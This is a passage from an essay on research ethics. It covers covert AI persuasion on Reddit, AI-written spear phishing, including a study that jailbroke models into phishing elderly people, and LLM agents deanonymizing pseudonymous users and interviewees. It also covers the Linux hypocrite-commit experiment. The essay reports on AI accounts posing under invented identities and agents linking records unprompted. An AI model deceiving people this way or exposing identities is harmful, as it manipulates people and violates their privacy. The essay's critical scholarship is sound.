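The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The university had told the moderators that it couldn't stop publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Within days of Lee's post, the researchers decided not to publish. They offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data. As with Microsoft's dataset of celebrity faces, the withdrawal came soon after bad publicity and without an order. By then, one researcher had told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

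The university does not seem to have announced the result of its investigation, and Reddit does not seem to have said what came of its legal demands. The university's committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Reddit said it was increasing its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

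The team made its draft private, but Retraction Watch had already saved a copy and linked to that instead. The moderators also released the AI comments, with Reddit's permission. Jaidka and Ahmed turned them into a labelled dataset and put it on GitHub. They decided their work was exempt from ethics board review because the comments were AI-written and contained nothing that would identify a person. This is reasonable, although the original team had tailored some comments to guesses about particular posters. The new dataset also comes from people who did not want to protect the original study. The moderators had left the comments online because members had "a right to know" what had happened to them.

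The draft is therefore still in use, but its success rates may matter less to researchers than they did to journalists. Jaidka and Ahmed cite the draft for its design and don't repeat its success rates. A large field experiment on covert AI persuasion from November 2026 doesn't include the Zurich draft among its 43 references. Two papers aren't enough to show a pattern. Anyone who cites the 18% should say that it comes from an interim analysis, because the draft states that the experiment was "still ongoing".

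The decision not to publish means that probably nobody will ever be able to check the results properly, as The Atlantic points out. The released comments aren't labeled by experimental condition, so other researchers can't redo the main comparison. The claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans remains in news stories, without the data that might confirm or correct it.

### Did people have to be unaware?

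The researchers' defence depends on the idea that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment. Several studies of AI persuasion had already been done with participants' consent, and they are a good test of that idea.

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 people, who each had a short online debate with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In some debates, the opponent also received basic facts the participant had supplied about themselves, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would move toward its side were about 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. Without them, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person.

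Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study in the same year, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Personalization had little effect on persuasion compared with extra training and better instructions. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is a useful finding for safety and one the Zurich experiment wasn't designed to produce.

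The two studies got different results on personalization, perhaps because they used different models and kinds of conversation. The Zurich results look more like those of the larger study, but 478 posts were too few to settle the question.

A follow-up, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when these experts had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

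Researchers can ask for consent without telling participants everything. With partial disclosure, people know they are in a study, but the researchers hold back a detail that would spoil it. According to Swissinfo, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who reviewed such studies, describe telling participants that a study is about news in general and explaining its real subject at the end, in a debriefing. But they say people should still know from the start that they are taking part in research and should agree to the use of their data. The Zurich team offered a debriefing without getting that agreement first. It also relied on the moderators to deliver the debriefing, so anyone who had left the forum by April might never have received it.

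All these experiments pay participants to have a political conversation that they might never have had otherwise, a weakness that the Zurich researchers correctly identified. In principle, a field test can show what happens when people go about their normal lives.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a way to do this with consent:

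1. They invited voters in three US states to use a new chatbot, and told them that they might encounter persuasive information.
2. After four weeks, they assigned 3,160 people at random to three groups.
3. For one group, the chatbot looked for natural chances to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. It did this for eight weeks.
4. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

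The single open conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how much views vary between people). Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. As a rough guide, the open conversation would have shifted a vote on the policy by 21 percentage points. The hidden arguments would have shifted it by about one point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

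Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3% of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But the mentions people did see had little effect either. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received at least one moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. A brief mention in a conversation about something else may be much less persuasive than a long argument. Compared with the control group, people in this group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

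Only a field test can provide this kind of knowledge, and these participants had consented. It also shows what was unusual about r/ChangeMyView. Everyone who posts there wants an argument, so a persuasive conversation is almost as certain there as in a paid survey. The Zurich team ran its experiment outside the laboratory, but in one of the few places online where people who want to hear an argument are easy to find. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects in studies haven't shown up in the real world, and a scarcity of willing listeners would help explain why.

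Consent affected who took part. Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. The participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. They also knew that persuasion was possible, which may have made them more alert, and they were paid to keep chatting, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them. These influences work in different directions, so the true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller, but it would have to be far larger to match the open conversation.

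The ethics boards at Yale and Columbia declared the study exempt. The study's ethics statement describes the consent process but doesn't mention debriefing. This is a gap because participants might want to know that a chatbot had argued against their opinions for two months.

None of these experiments answers exactly the question that the Zurich team asked, because none put AI accounts with invented lives into a community of people who trusted each other. But the Zurich team's own results can't show whether the invented survivors and counsellors persuaded anyone, because the team never assigned some comments to include a false identity and others to leave it out.

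It seems possible to run the Reddit test with consent. Researchers could invite people to a private debating forum, warn them that some members might be AI and some might misrepresent themselves, and reveal which ones at the end. People would be more suspicious than on Reddit, and a new forum wouldn't have Reddit's sense of community. But the researchers could vary the false identities at random and follow up weeks later to see whether opinions had really changed.

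The Zurich experiment did add evidence about detection. The team reported that no user suspected its accounts of using AI, which is worrying, and a forum full of warned volunteers couldn't have shown it. But Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Of the 34 accounts that Jaidka and Ahmed counted, only 13 were still active when the moderators published their list.

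### Phishing emails to people who signed up

Consent is possible in phishing tests because a volunteer can agree to receive emails for a study without knowing which ones are fake or when they will arrive.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 participants and divided them into four groups. Spear phishing means fraud aimed at a particular person, so an AI system first collected public information about the people it would write to. This information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers then counted how many people clicked a link:

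| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, not personalized | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI without human help | 54% |
| Written by AI with some human help | 56% |

The groups averaged about 25 people, so one person's click changes a rate by about four points, and the study can't show which of the three personalized methods is best. But the gap between all three and the ordinary emails is much too large to be due to chance. The main result for security is that AI matched the experts without human help, which makes personalized fraud cheap. The models tested are about two years old, and current ones could well do better.

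In an earlier experiment with 112 participants, Heiding and different colleagues asked people why they did or didn't click. Researchers can easily ask volunteers such questions, and the answers may help them design warnings. The Zurich team knew only whether a comment earned a delta and what the poster chose to write.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen tested whether six leading AI models would produce phishing emails despite their safeguards, and found serious failures in several. They then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for one. This rate is lower than in the earlier study, but age is only one of several possible explanations, because the two studies also used different emails and recruited people differently.

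Consent makes the click rates hard to interpret. Volunteers who are expecting something may check their inbox more carefully than usual, which would make phishing look less effective than it is. Or they may click on a strange email because they assume it is part of the study and safe. Nobody can tell from the results which effect was stronger. The 2024 comparison between groups is more reliable, because the people who got the ordinary emails had signed up for the same study. If volunteering had made everyone careless, the ordinary emails should have drawn many clicks too.

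The volunteers may also differ from the people most at risk. Someone who joins a study through a university or a group for older people may have more support, or more interest in technology, than someone who lives alone and rarely uses email. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting through banks or social services, but they would then have to make sure nobody felt obliged to take part.

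A larger loss of realism comes from measuring only whether people click a link. A criminal wants a password or a payment, and many people who open a link become suspicious before they hand over either. The share who would lose money is therefore probably much lower than the share who click. Skipping consent would not remove this limit unless researchers actually stole from participants.

An unannounced test would better estimate how people react when they aren't expecting anything. Many employers already send fake phishing emails to their staff for training. Researchers could send the same set of emails to volunteers and, with an employer's agreement, to staff who had no specific warning. Comparing the click rates would give an estimate of how much asking for consent changes the results of phishing studies. The employees wouldn't have given individual consent, so an ethics board would have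 to decide whether the employer's permission was enough, and whether managers should ever learn who clicked.

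## Identifying pseudonymous people with language models

Researchers can tell whether a deanonymization test has named the right person only if they already know who that person is, whereas they can measure a phishing email's success by counting clicks. For the people who most need protection, such as a whistleblower posting under a pseudonym, nobody should have that information. Invented people, like synthetic faces, are no use here because there is no real person to identify.

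In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues reported a way around this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Lermen had also worked on Heiding's phishing tests. The team wanted to know how often language models could link pseudonymous accounts to real people, but decided not to try to identify anyone who was actually hiding their identity on the sites they studied.

### Two ways to know the answer in advance

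One design relies on people who have already identified themselves. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, lets users write a short bio, and some link to their page on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. Lermen and colleagues found 338 such users and hid the connection:

1. A language model summarised each person's posts.
2. The researchers had names, personal web addresses and account names removed, along with other details that would lead straight to the person in a search. Employers, universities, hobbies and colleagues' names stayed in.
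3. An AI agent with web search got the edited summary and tried to work out who the person was.
4. The researchers compared its answer with the LinkedIn page.

A correct answer reveals nothing new, since the person had published the link.

In the other design, which needs no names, the researchers divided one Reddit user's comments into two sets and tested whether a program could tell that the same person had written both. One version split the comments by date, leaving out a year in the middle. Another separated comments in the largest film forum from those in five smaller ones.

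Both designs probably make the task too easy. Suppose an engineer links to her LinkedIn page. She has no reason to hide where she works, so over the years she mentions her employer, her home town and a talk she gave at a conference. Those details remain after the link is deleted. A colleague who posts anonymously about the employer's safety failures would avoid mentioning the talk and might change some details. The test measures how easy it is to identify people like the first engineer, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

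Matching two halves of one account's history is probably easier than matching two accounts that a person keeps separate. A man who has spent six years on Reddit discussing beekeeping and his local football club will mention both in each half of his history. If he opened a second account to talk about his drinking, he would probably leave them out. The test that split histories by date also used only people with at least 200 comments over three years or more, which gave the program plenty of text to compare. The missing year between the halves makes the task harder in one respect, because they don't discuss the same news, but this seems unlikely to offset the advantages.

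Lermen and colleagues are somewhat reassured by their good results in several settings. Those results help show that the method isn't limited to one website, but testing in several settings can't correct a bias they share.

Volunteers could provide a more realistic test. In one part of *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an agent searched 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 possible users. It named one person, and the researchers could confirm the answer because they knew who was in the group. A larger study could recruit people who keep a separate anonymous account and are willing to reveal it to the researchers. The most worried people would again stay away, but the participants would at least have tried to keep their accounts separate.

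### How often the models were right

On the open web, the agent named 251 of the Hacker News users and was right about 226. Its precision, meaning the share of its answers that were correct, was therefore 90%. Its recall, the share of all 338 people it identified, was 67%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues also tried two small groups of Reddit users whose names they knew from their usernames or from LinkedIn links they had posted:

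| People | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 |
| 25 Reddit users in academic forums | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 36 Reddit users seeking career advice | 9 | 1 | 26 |

(The first row adds up to 337, one short of the total.) The career group was probably harder because many of its members discussed software jobs without naming an employer or a project.

In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A program summarised the profiles, drew up a shortlist of similar accounts, compared these more carefully and gave its best match a confidence score. Accepting only high scores reduces mistakes but leaves more people unidentified. At 99% precision, the program correctly matched 45.1% of the people, or about 445, and made four or five wrong matches. An older statistical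 method, based on a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, correctly matched 0.1%.

The 45.1% figure is not very stable. When the researchers studied the effect of the number of accounts, they got 33.0% for the same 89,000 accounts at the same precision. With so few errors allowed, one or two confident mistakes can change the result a lot. The result at 90% precision is more stable, with figures of 54.2% and 55.2%.

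| Matching test | People sought | Accounts searched | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit, split by date | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Reddit, split by film forum | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

In the film test, the program used only people's opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts little is therefore much safer than the headline figures suggest, at least from this kind of matching.

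### Would the precision hold up for people who are hiding?

Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for ordinary accounts than in their test. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, because a careful attacker has no reason to make more mistakes about an average person than about the people in the test. This is plausible, but precision could still fall, because it also depends on the number of right answers. If the agent tried 338 people who were really hiding their identities, found only 34 and still made 25 mistakes, its precision would fall from 90% to 58%.

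There is a similar problem with the matching tests, in which everyone had an account to be found. Most people on LinkedIn presumably have no Hacker News account, so every match a program proposes for them is wrong. The paper gives a formula for this, where π is the share of people who have a match:

precision = π × right / (π × right + π × wrong + (1 − π) × false alarms)

"Right" and "wrong" are the rates of correct and incorrect guesses for people who have a match, and "false alarms" is the rate of guesses for people who don't. The researchers used the Reddit histories split by date to calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their attack would find about 9% of the people with matches at 90% precision.

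The data are too limited to support that estimate. The formula allows at most about one false alarm per million people without a match, but the test included only 5,000 such people. A single false alarm among them would have cut precision to around 4%. The program apparently made none at that level of confidence, but a program that makes one error in 10,000 attempts would also often make none in 5,000. An attacker who searched for a whole company's employees on an unrelated forum might therefore accuse many more innocent people than these results suggest.

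The tests still show that models can cheaply do work that used to take a skilled investigator hours, but the number of pseudonymous people the models would identify is much less certain.

### Six, then nine, of 125 scientists

Lermen and colleagues made one exception to their rule against trying to identify people whose identities were hidden. The exception involved 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025, in which its model Claude asked people how they used AI at work. Anthropic (2025) says it recruited the participants through crowdwork platforms and that 125 of them were scientists. The company redacted some details before publication.

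Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, began testing the redaction within a day. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who had discussed published work, and an agent to search for the publications. The agent reported very high confidence in seven matches. Li read the interviews and papers for these seven and accepted six matches, a quarter of the 24 attempted. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

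Some of the six had described a thesis, which has a single author, so finding it pointed to one person. Others had described a paper with several authors, so finding it only narrowed down who they might be.

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, but two of the interviews contradicted the named person's academic profile, which left nine. Ko and colleagues independently matched six. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later searched all 1,250 interviews and matched 43, accepting a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts.

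None of these teams had a list of the real names, so their numbers are estimates, unlike the 226 from Hacker News. Reading the papers closely, as Li did, gives fairly good evidence of a match when an interview and a thesis share many unusual details. Repeating the search gives weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

Being identified could harm the scientists. Li reports that some doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and some described using AI in ways an employer or journal might not allow.

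### What the scientists had agreed to

Anthropic states that all participants gave informed consent to the analysis of their interviews and the public release of the transcripts. That is much more than anyone in MS-Celeb-1M agreed to. But Li points out that the company hasn't published the full consent process, and that participants may have expected to stay anonymous. In the interviews with the general workforce, Claude told participants to "rest assured that anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

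Anthropic's privacy team and the dataset's main contact replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts, and that the company had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to be anonymous. They called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson made a similar point in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), adding that none of the responses had been attributed to anyone.

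Anthropic is right that it didn't name anyone, and a participant who read the consent form carefully may have understood the risk. But participants could hardly have followed the advice strictly and still answered the interview questions. Claude asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output, which made the papers findable, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail. Agreeing to publication also doesn't mean agreeing to have someone search for your name, and it is unclear whether anyone told the scientists that an AI agent might be able to do that.

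The four studies differ in what they report about ethics review:

| Study | Interviews attempted | Matches | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 6 | None mentioned |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 | Approved by ETH Zurich's board |
| Ko and colleagues | Up to 125 | 6 | Approved as research on existing data |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 43 | Judged exempt |

An American board could easily reach the last two outcomes, because the Common Rule has an exemption for publicly available information. Anthropic doesn't mention a board in its account of the interviews, and it probably didn't need one.

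Nobody appears to have told the scientists. Li wrote to Anthropic on 5 December 2025, a day after the release, and asked it to take down the dataset or at least hide it temporarily, explain the problem to the participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic changed the dataset's description to make clear that people had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. It had done nothing else as of 8 January 2026, and there is no sign that it has since withdrawn the dataset.

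This was an unusually good opportunity for a withdrawal. Most of the face datasets had been online for years before their creators removed them, but few people can have downloaded the interviews after one day. Anthropic could also have hidden only the interviews with scientists, a tenth of the collection, while it asked those scientists what they wanted. However, the participants had agreed to publication, and Li's evidence at that point concerned only a handful of them. But asking would have taken little effort, and the crowdwork platforms could presumably have passed on a message. The messages could also have asked people to confirm or deny a match, which would have given the researchers the true answers they lacked. Writing to the scientists directly would have been riskier for researchers, since a wrong match would point a stranger to somebody else's interview.

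Anthropic has since changed its practice somewhat. For interviews completed from 23 March 2026, it says it may publish responses with identifying details removed, "consistent with the choices you make during a session". In another project that year, outside researchers studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude through what Anthropic describes as a privacy-preserving analysis tool. This approach limits the questions researchers can ask, but it doesn't put raw transcripts online.

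### Invented Reddit users

Researchers can avoid some of these problems with synthetic text. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that language models could infer things like a Reddit user's location or income from their comments almost as well as people could. They didn't release the comments, for privacy reasons, so nobody else could repeat the test on the same data. Their group then built a replacement called SynthPAI. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, describe how they made it:

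1. GPT-4 invented 300 people, each with eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and place of birth. It also gave each one a writing style.
2. The researchers set up a language model to play each person, and had these characters discuss 103 topics on an imitation of Reddit. The characters' instructions were to let their background show without stating it.
3. GPT-4 noted what a reader could infer from each comment. The researchers then reviewed all 7,823 comments and corrected the labels.

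People asked to tell SynthPAI's comments from real ones barely did better than guessing. Yukhymenko and colleagues used SynthPAI to repeat the 2023 study's main experiments on 18 language models, and reported the same conclusions as with real comments. This is good evidence that researchers can use SynthPAI to compare how much personal information models infer, or to test whether a privacy tool helps.

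SynthPAI is weaker evidence about how often a model would be right about a real person. Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* that SynthPAI's users have written fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users, and that its makers kept out explicit clues. Real people sometimes just say where they live, so a model may do better on them. It may also do worse, because GPT-4 may have written a nurse's posts to fit a stereotype of nurses, which another language model might recognise more easily than a real nurse's writing.

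SynthPAI also can't be used to test the final step, going from a list of attributes to a name, because its people have no web pages. Ko and colleagues avoided this problem by making pairs of small synthetic tables, one anonymous and one with identities, with exactly one person in both. They then asked AI agents for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In 77% of these tests, Claude 4.5 linked the two records without being asked to identify anyone. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to 7%. Synthetic data suits this question well because it concerns what a model does with a match, not how easy a real person is to find.

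Wen and Li chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work, and had linked to pages about themselves. A language model wrote a fictional interview for each person in the style of Anthropic's interviews, using facts from those pages but disguising names. Readers couldn't tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers know whom each interview is based on, and an agent can find real pages about that person.

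The best models identified about 48% of these people, compared with stable matches for 3.4% of Anthropic's interviews. The later test used stronger models and a less strict standard, but the choice of people probably explains much of the difference. Journalists, filmmakers and company founders made up more than two-fifths of the 822, and anyone who holds a public question-and-answer session is likely to be easy to find. Counting only confident answers, the models identified an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. Like the Hacker News test, this one is better for comparing models and defences than for estimating the risk to an average person.

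One of its comparisons is directly relevant to Anthropic's redaction. In a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, software that masks names and similar details reduced the average success rate only from 75% to 62%. A job, a project and a date can identify someone without any names. Without searching, three models identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 people from what they had learned in training, so taking down a web page wouldn't necessarily hide the person it describes.

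### What the researchers kept secret

All four teams rightly withheld the identities they found, but as a result readers can't tell how many different people the studies identified. Li reported six scientists, Ko's group six and Lermen's group nine, and Ko and colleagues say they can't tell whether their six are the same as Li's. Together the three studies may have found as few as nine people or as many as 21. A trusted outsider could compare the lists without publishing them.

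Lermen and colleagues also withheld the data from their tests with known answers. Although the accounts were public, a Hacker News user can later delete the LinkedIn link from their bio, and a published dataset would preserve it, much as Open Images preserved Marie's photo. Reddit users had already lost that kind of control over their comments because bulk copies were available on Academic Torrents, where the researchers got them.

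Their decision to withhold the code is harder to assess. They justify publishing the study by saying that any moderately capable attacker could already do the same with available models. If so, withholding the code won't stop such an attacker. They reply, in effect, that a finished tool would make the attack trivial for everyone else, which is a fair point about a jealous former partner who can't program. But Li reports similar success using only consumer chatbots with web search, so the protection is probably small and will shrink as chatbots improve. It is also incomplete, because the paper's appendix prints several prompts from the Reddit test.

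The secrecy makes the results harder to check. Another group could build its own version, but if it got 30% instead of 45.1%, nobody would know whether the difference came from the people, the models or the instructions. Li also declined to tell Northeastern University which model she had used. That seems harder to justify than withholding the prompts, because several widely available models can do this, and knowing the model would help other researchers interpret the result.

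Ko and colleagues made a more useful choice about what to release. They published the code for their test on invented tables, which anyone can run without exposing a real person, and withheld the evidence that led to real people. Wen and Li can't do quite the same because their fictional interviews point to real people, so they are designing a service that would let approved researchers test models and defences without receiving the transcripts or the answers. Lermen and colleagues could offer something similar for their Hacker News test, or let one independent group rerun it under a confidentiality agreement.

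## Ethics review for people who never enrolled in the study

Before an ethics board considers what a study might do to people, it decides whether the study has any human subjects. In late 2020, the University of Minnesota's board decided that an experiment on the people who check changes to the Linux operating system involved no human subjects. Those people had spent time reviewing deliberately faulty code from researchers who hid their identities, and some of them were furious when they found out.

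### The experiment on Linux's maintainers

Anyone can propose a change to the kernel, the core of Linux, by emailing it to the developers. Maintainers review each proposed change, called a patch, before it goes in. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two Minnesota computer scientists, wanted to know whether an attacker could get a security flaw past the maintainers by hiding it in a small, useful-looking fix. In August 2020 they sent four such patches from anonymous email accounts. One turned out to be valid, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), and the maintainers accepted none of the other three.

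In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) say they took some precautions. They kept each patch under five lines, and if a maintainer approved one, they would immediately point out the flaw and supply a correct fix. They admitted wasting the maintainers' time and said they couldn't think of a better way to run the study.

Wu and Lu hadn't asked the ethics board first because they "honestly did not think this is human research". In November 2020 Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter, and people objected. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading conference that had already accepted the paper, then told the researchers to consult their board, which found that the study wasn't human-subjects research. Wu and Lu say this was because they studied a process instead of individual behaviour, collected no personal information and wrote to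 the community as a whole. The board doesn't seem to have published its own reasons.

The wording of the Common Rule helps explain the decision. Emailing a maintainer is clearly an interaction, but that isn't enough by itself, because a human subject is someone *about whom* the researcher obtains information. If the study is about how Linux handles patches, a board can conclude that the researchers learned nothing about the maintainers themselves. That reading seems strained, because whether a maintainer notices a flaw is information about how well that person did their job. But it is possible, and it means the board doesn't consider the people the researchers deceived.

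The conference's committee later examined the documents and concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail about the experiment (IEEE S&P, 2021). The committee also regretted having sent the researchers to the board after the experiment, since a board should decide before an experiment begins.

Like the Zurich team on Reddit, the University of Minnesota researchers thought asking permission would ruin the test. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they wrote that the maintainers, if asked, would have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches".

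### How the maintainers reacted

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of the same group sent poor-quality patches from a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, assumed they were part of the earlier experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote, according to Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*. He told other maintainers to reject future patches from the university by default, and proposed removing 190 already in Linux. Another 68 needed checking by hand.

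The researchers said those 190 patches had nothing to do with the experiment and that they had sent them in good faith. The maintainers eventually kept most of them, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. But they had to check the patches first, and the official report on the incident thanked 85 people for this work, as the developer David Wheeler noted in a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

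The experiment's greatest harm came from lost trust, and it fell mostly on people who had never received one of the faulty patches. It also affected other Minnesota researchers who contributed to Linux but had no part in the experiment. A reviewer who looked only at the safety of each patch, as the Zurich team looked only at the content of each comment, would have missed both groups.

### Why the researchers withdrew the paper

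Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on 26 April, saying they didn't want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have anyone treat the paper as a model. They had studied the Linux community without its permission, and now thought they should have asked its leaders beforehand.

That would have been a workable compromise. A few leaders could have approved the test and stopped any faulty patch, while the maintainers who reviewed the patches remained unaware. Someone representing the maintainers could then have refused the test, although individual maintainers would not have given informed consent. Wu and Lu said they had reported their findings to the Linux community before submitting the paper. But Linderud and Torres-Arias, two security specialists who asked the conference to reconsider, wrote that members of the kernel's core team seemed never to have heard of the study.

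The researchers withdrew the paper while the conference's chairs were preparing a vote on whether to retract it. By then the whole committee had examined the study and found scientific problems as well. The maintainers had rejected the faulty patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the hidden flaws, so the experiment gave little support to the paper's main claims. The committee thought a controlled test on a simulated software project would have produced results at least as good with much less risk.

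None of this had come up during the original review. Four reviewers had put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up.

### The Menlo Report's wider duty of care

The conference judged the experiment by a different standard from the university board's. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, sets out ethical principles for computer security research. It adapts the three principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, the document behind the Common Rule: respect for persons, beneficence (doing more good than harm) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest.

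Its most important change is to the first question a reviewer asks. Instead of whether a study has human subjects, the reviewer asks whether it has "human-harming potential". Computer research often affects people through a machine or a network, so a researcher can harm a great many people without dealing directly with any of them. The report therefore tells researchers to begin by listing stakeholders, meaning everyone with something at stake in the study. These include

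- users of the systems involved, and victims of any crime under study, even if they aren't research subjects;
- companies that own the networks or platforms;
- governments and society as a whole; and
- criminals, because they may read the published results and use them.

Researchers then weigh the likely harms and benefits for all these groups. They also prepare for unlikely but serious accidents, for instance by keeping a list of people to notify.

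The Menlo approach includes criminals among the people a reviewer considers, which makes later misuse part of the assessment. The Common Rule, by contrast, tells boards to leave out the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Under the Menlo approach, a reviewer of a face dataset could consider everyone a model trained on it might identify, and a reviewer of Lermen and colleagues' deanonymization study could ask whether its published prompts would help a stalker.

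Researchers can list more stakeholders without needing consent from all of them. Under the report's guidance, they don't have to ask millions of internet users, which would be impossible, and a network's owner may sometimes be able to agree for its customers. The report also discusses phishing studies in which researchers never tell people about the deception, because learning of it might upset them more than a real attack would. It leaves that decision to an ethics board.

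IEEE S&P's committee couldn't agree on whether Linux's maintainers were human subjects, but it could apply the Menlo principles without settling that question. It found that the study had violated the autonomy of "secondary stakeholders" and that a less harmful method was available.

The weakness is enforcement, since the Menlo Report recommends no particular way to make researchers follow it and nobody has to approve the list of stakeholders. A good list is also hard to write. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) focuses on this first step and works through examples from its authors' own lab.

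### What security conferences require

Security conferences have given the Menlo principles some force by asking authors to apply them. After the Linux case, IEEE S&P announced that from 2022 an ethics committee would review any paper that authors or reviewers flagged. The committee could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if an ethics board had approved the study.

USENIX Security, another of the four leading conferences in the field, went further. Every paper for its 2026 edition needed an ethics appendix of up to a page. USENIX expected authors to list everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, including the research team. They also had to describe the harms they hadn't managed to prevent, and justify both doing the study and publishing it. In its guidelines, USENIX warns that "sometimes, the most ethical path is not to do the research". It doesn't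 accept approval from an ethics board as a substitute for this analysis, because boards aren't expected to know much about security research.

Some of the rules would have applied directly to the Linux experiment. Researchers who test a live service without consent must consider how much work the test will create for the people who run it, and look for other methods even if these are harder. They should normally debrief anyone they deceive. The guidelines also explicitly call it unethical to foresee a harm, cause it anyway and then write about how others might avoid it.

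USENIX made the appendix optional in its 2027 call for papers, whose first deadline was in August 2026, though it still "strongly" encourages one. Reviewers will continue to judge the ethics of every paper and can recommend rejection. The organisers say they expect established methods to need little analysis and want to save the effort for new or serious risks.

They may have been responding to the experience of earlier years. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers from the four conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. When USENIX Security made the section compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section. Interviewees complained that the rules differed between conferences and changed from year to year. Several warned that too much regulation would lead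 people to have a language model write the section.

That is a real risk, since a language model can produce a plausible page about stakeholders in seconds. But when the appendix is optional, the researchers most likely to leave it out are those who don't see an ethical problem, as Wu and Lu didn't. The new rule relies on reviewers to notice the problem, as IEEE S&P relied on them in 2020.

Conferences can also publish their objections alongside a paper. The USENIX Security committee did this in 2023, when it accepted a paper for its technical contributions but attached a statement that some of the experiments raised "significant ethical concerns". Readers could at least see the problem, unlike readers of the NeurIPS paper, which replaced its Duke results without notice.

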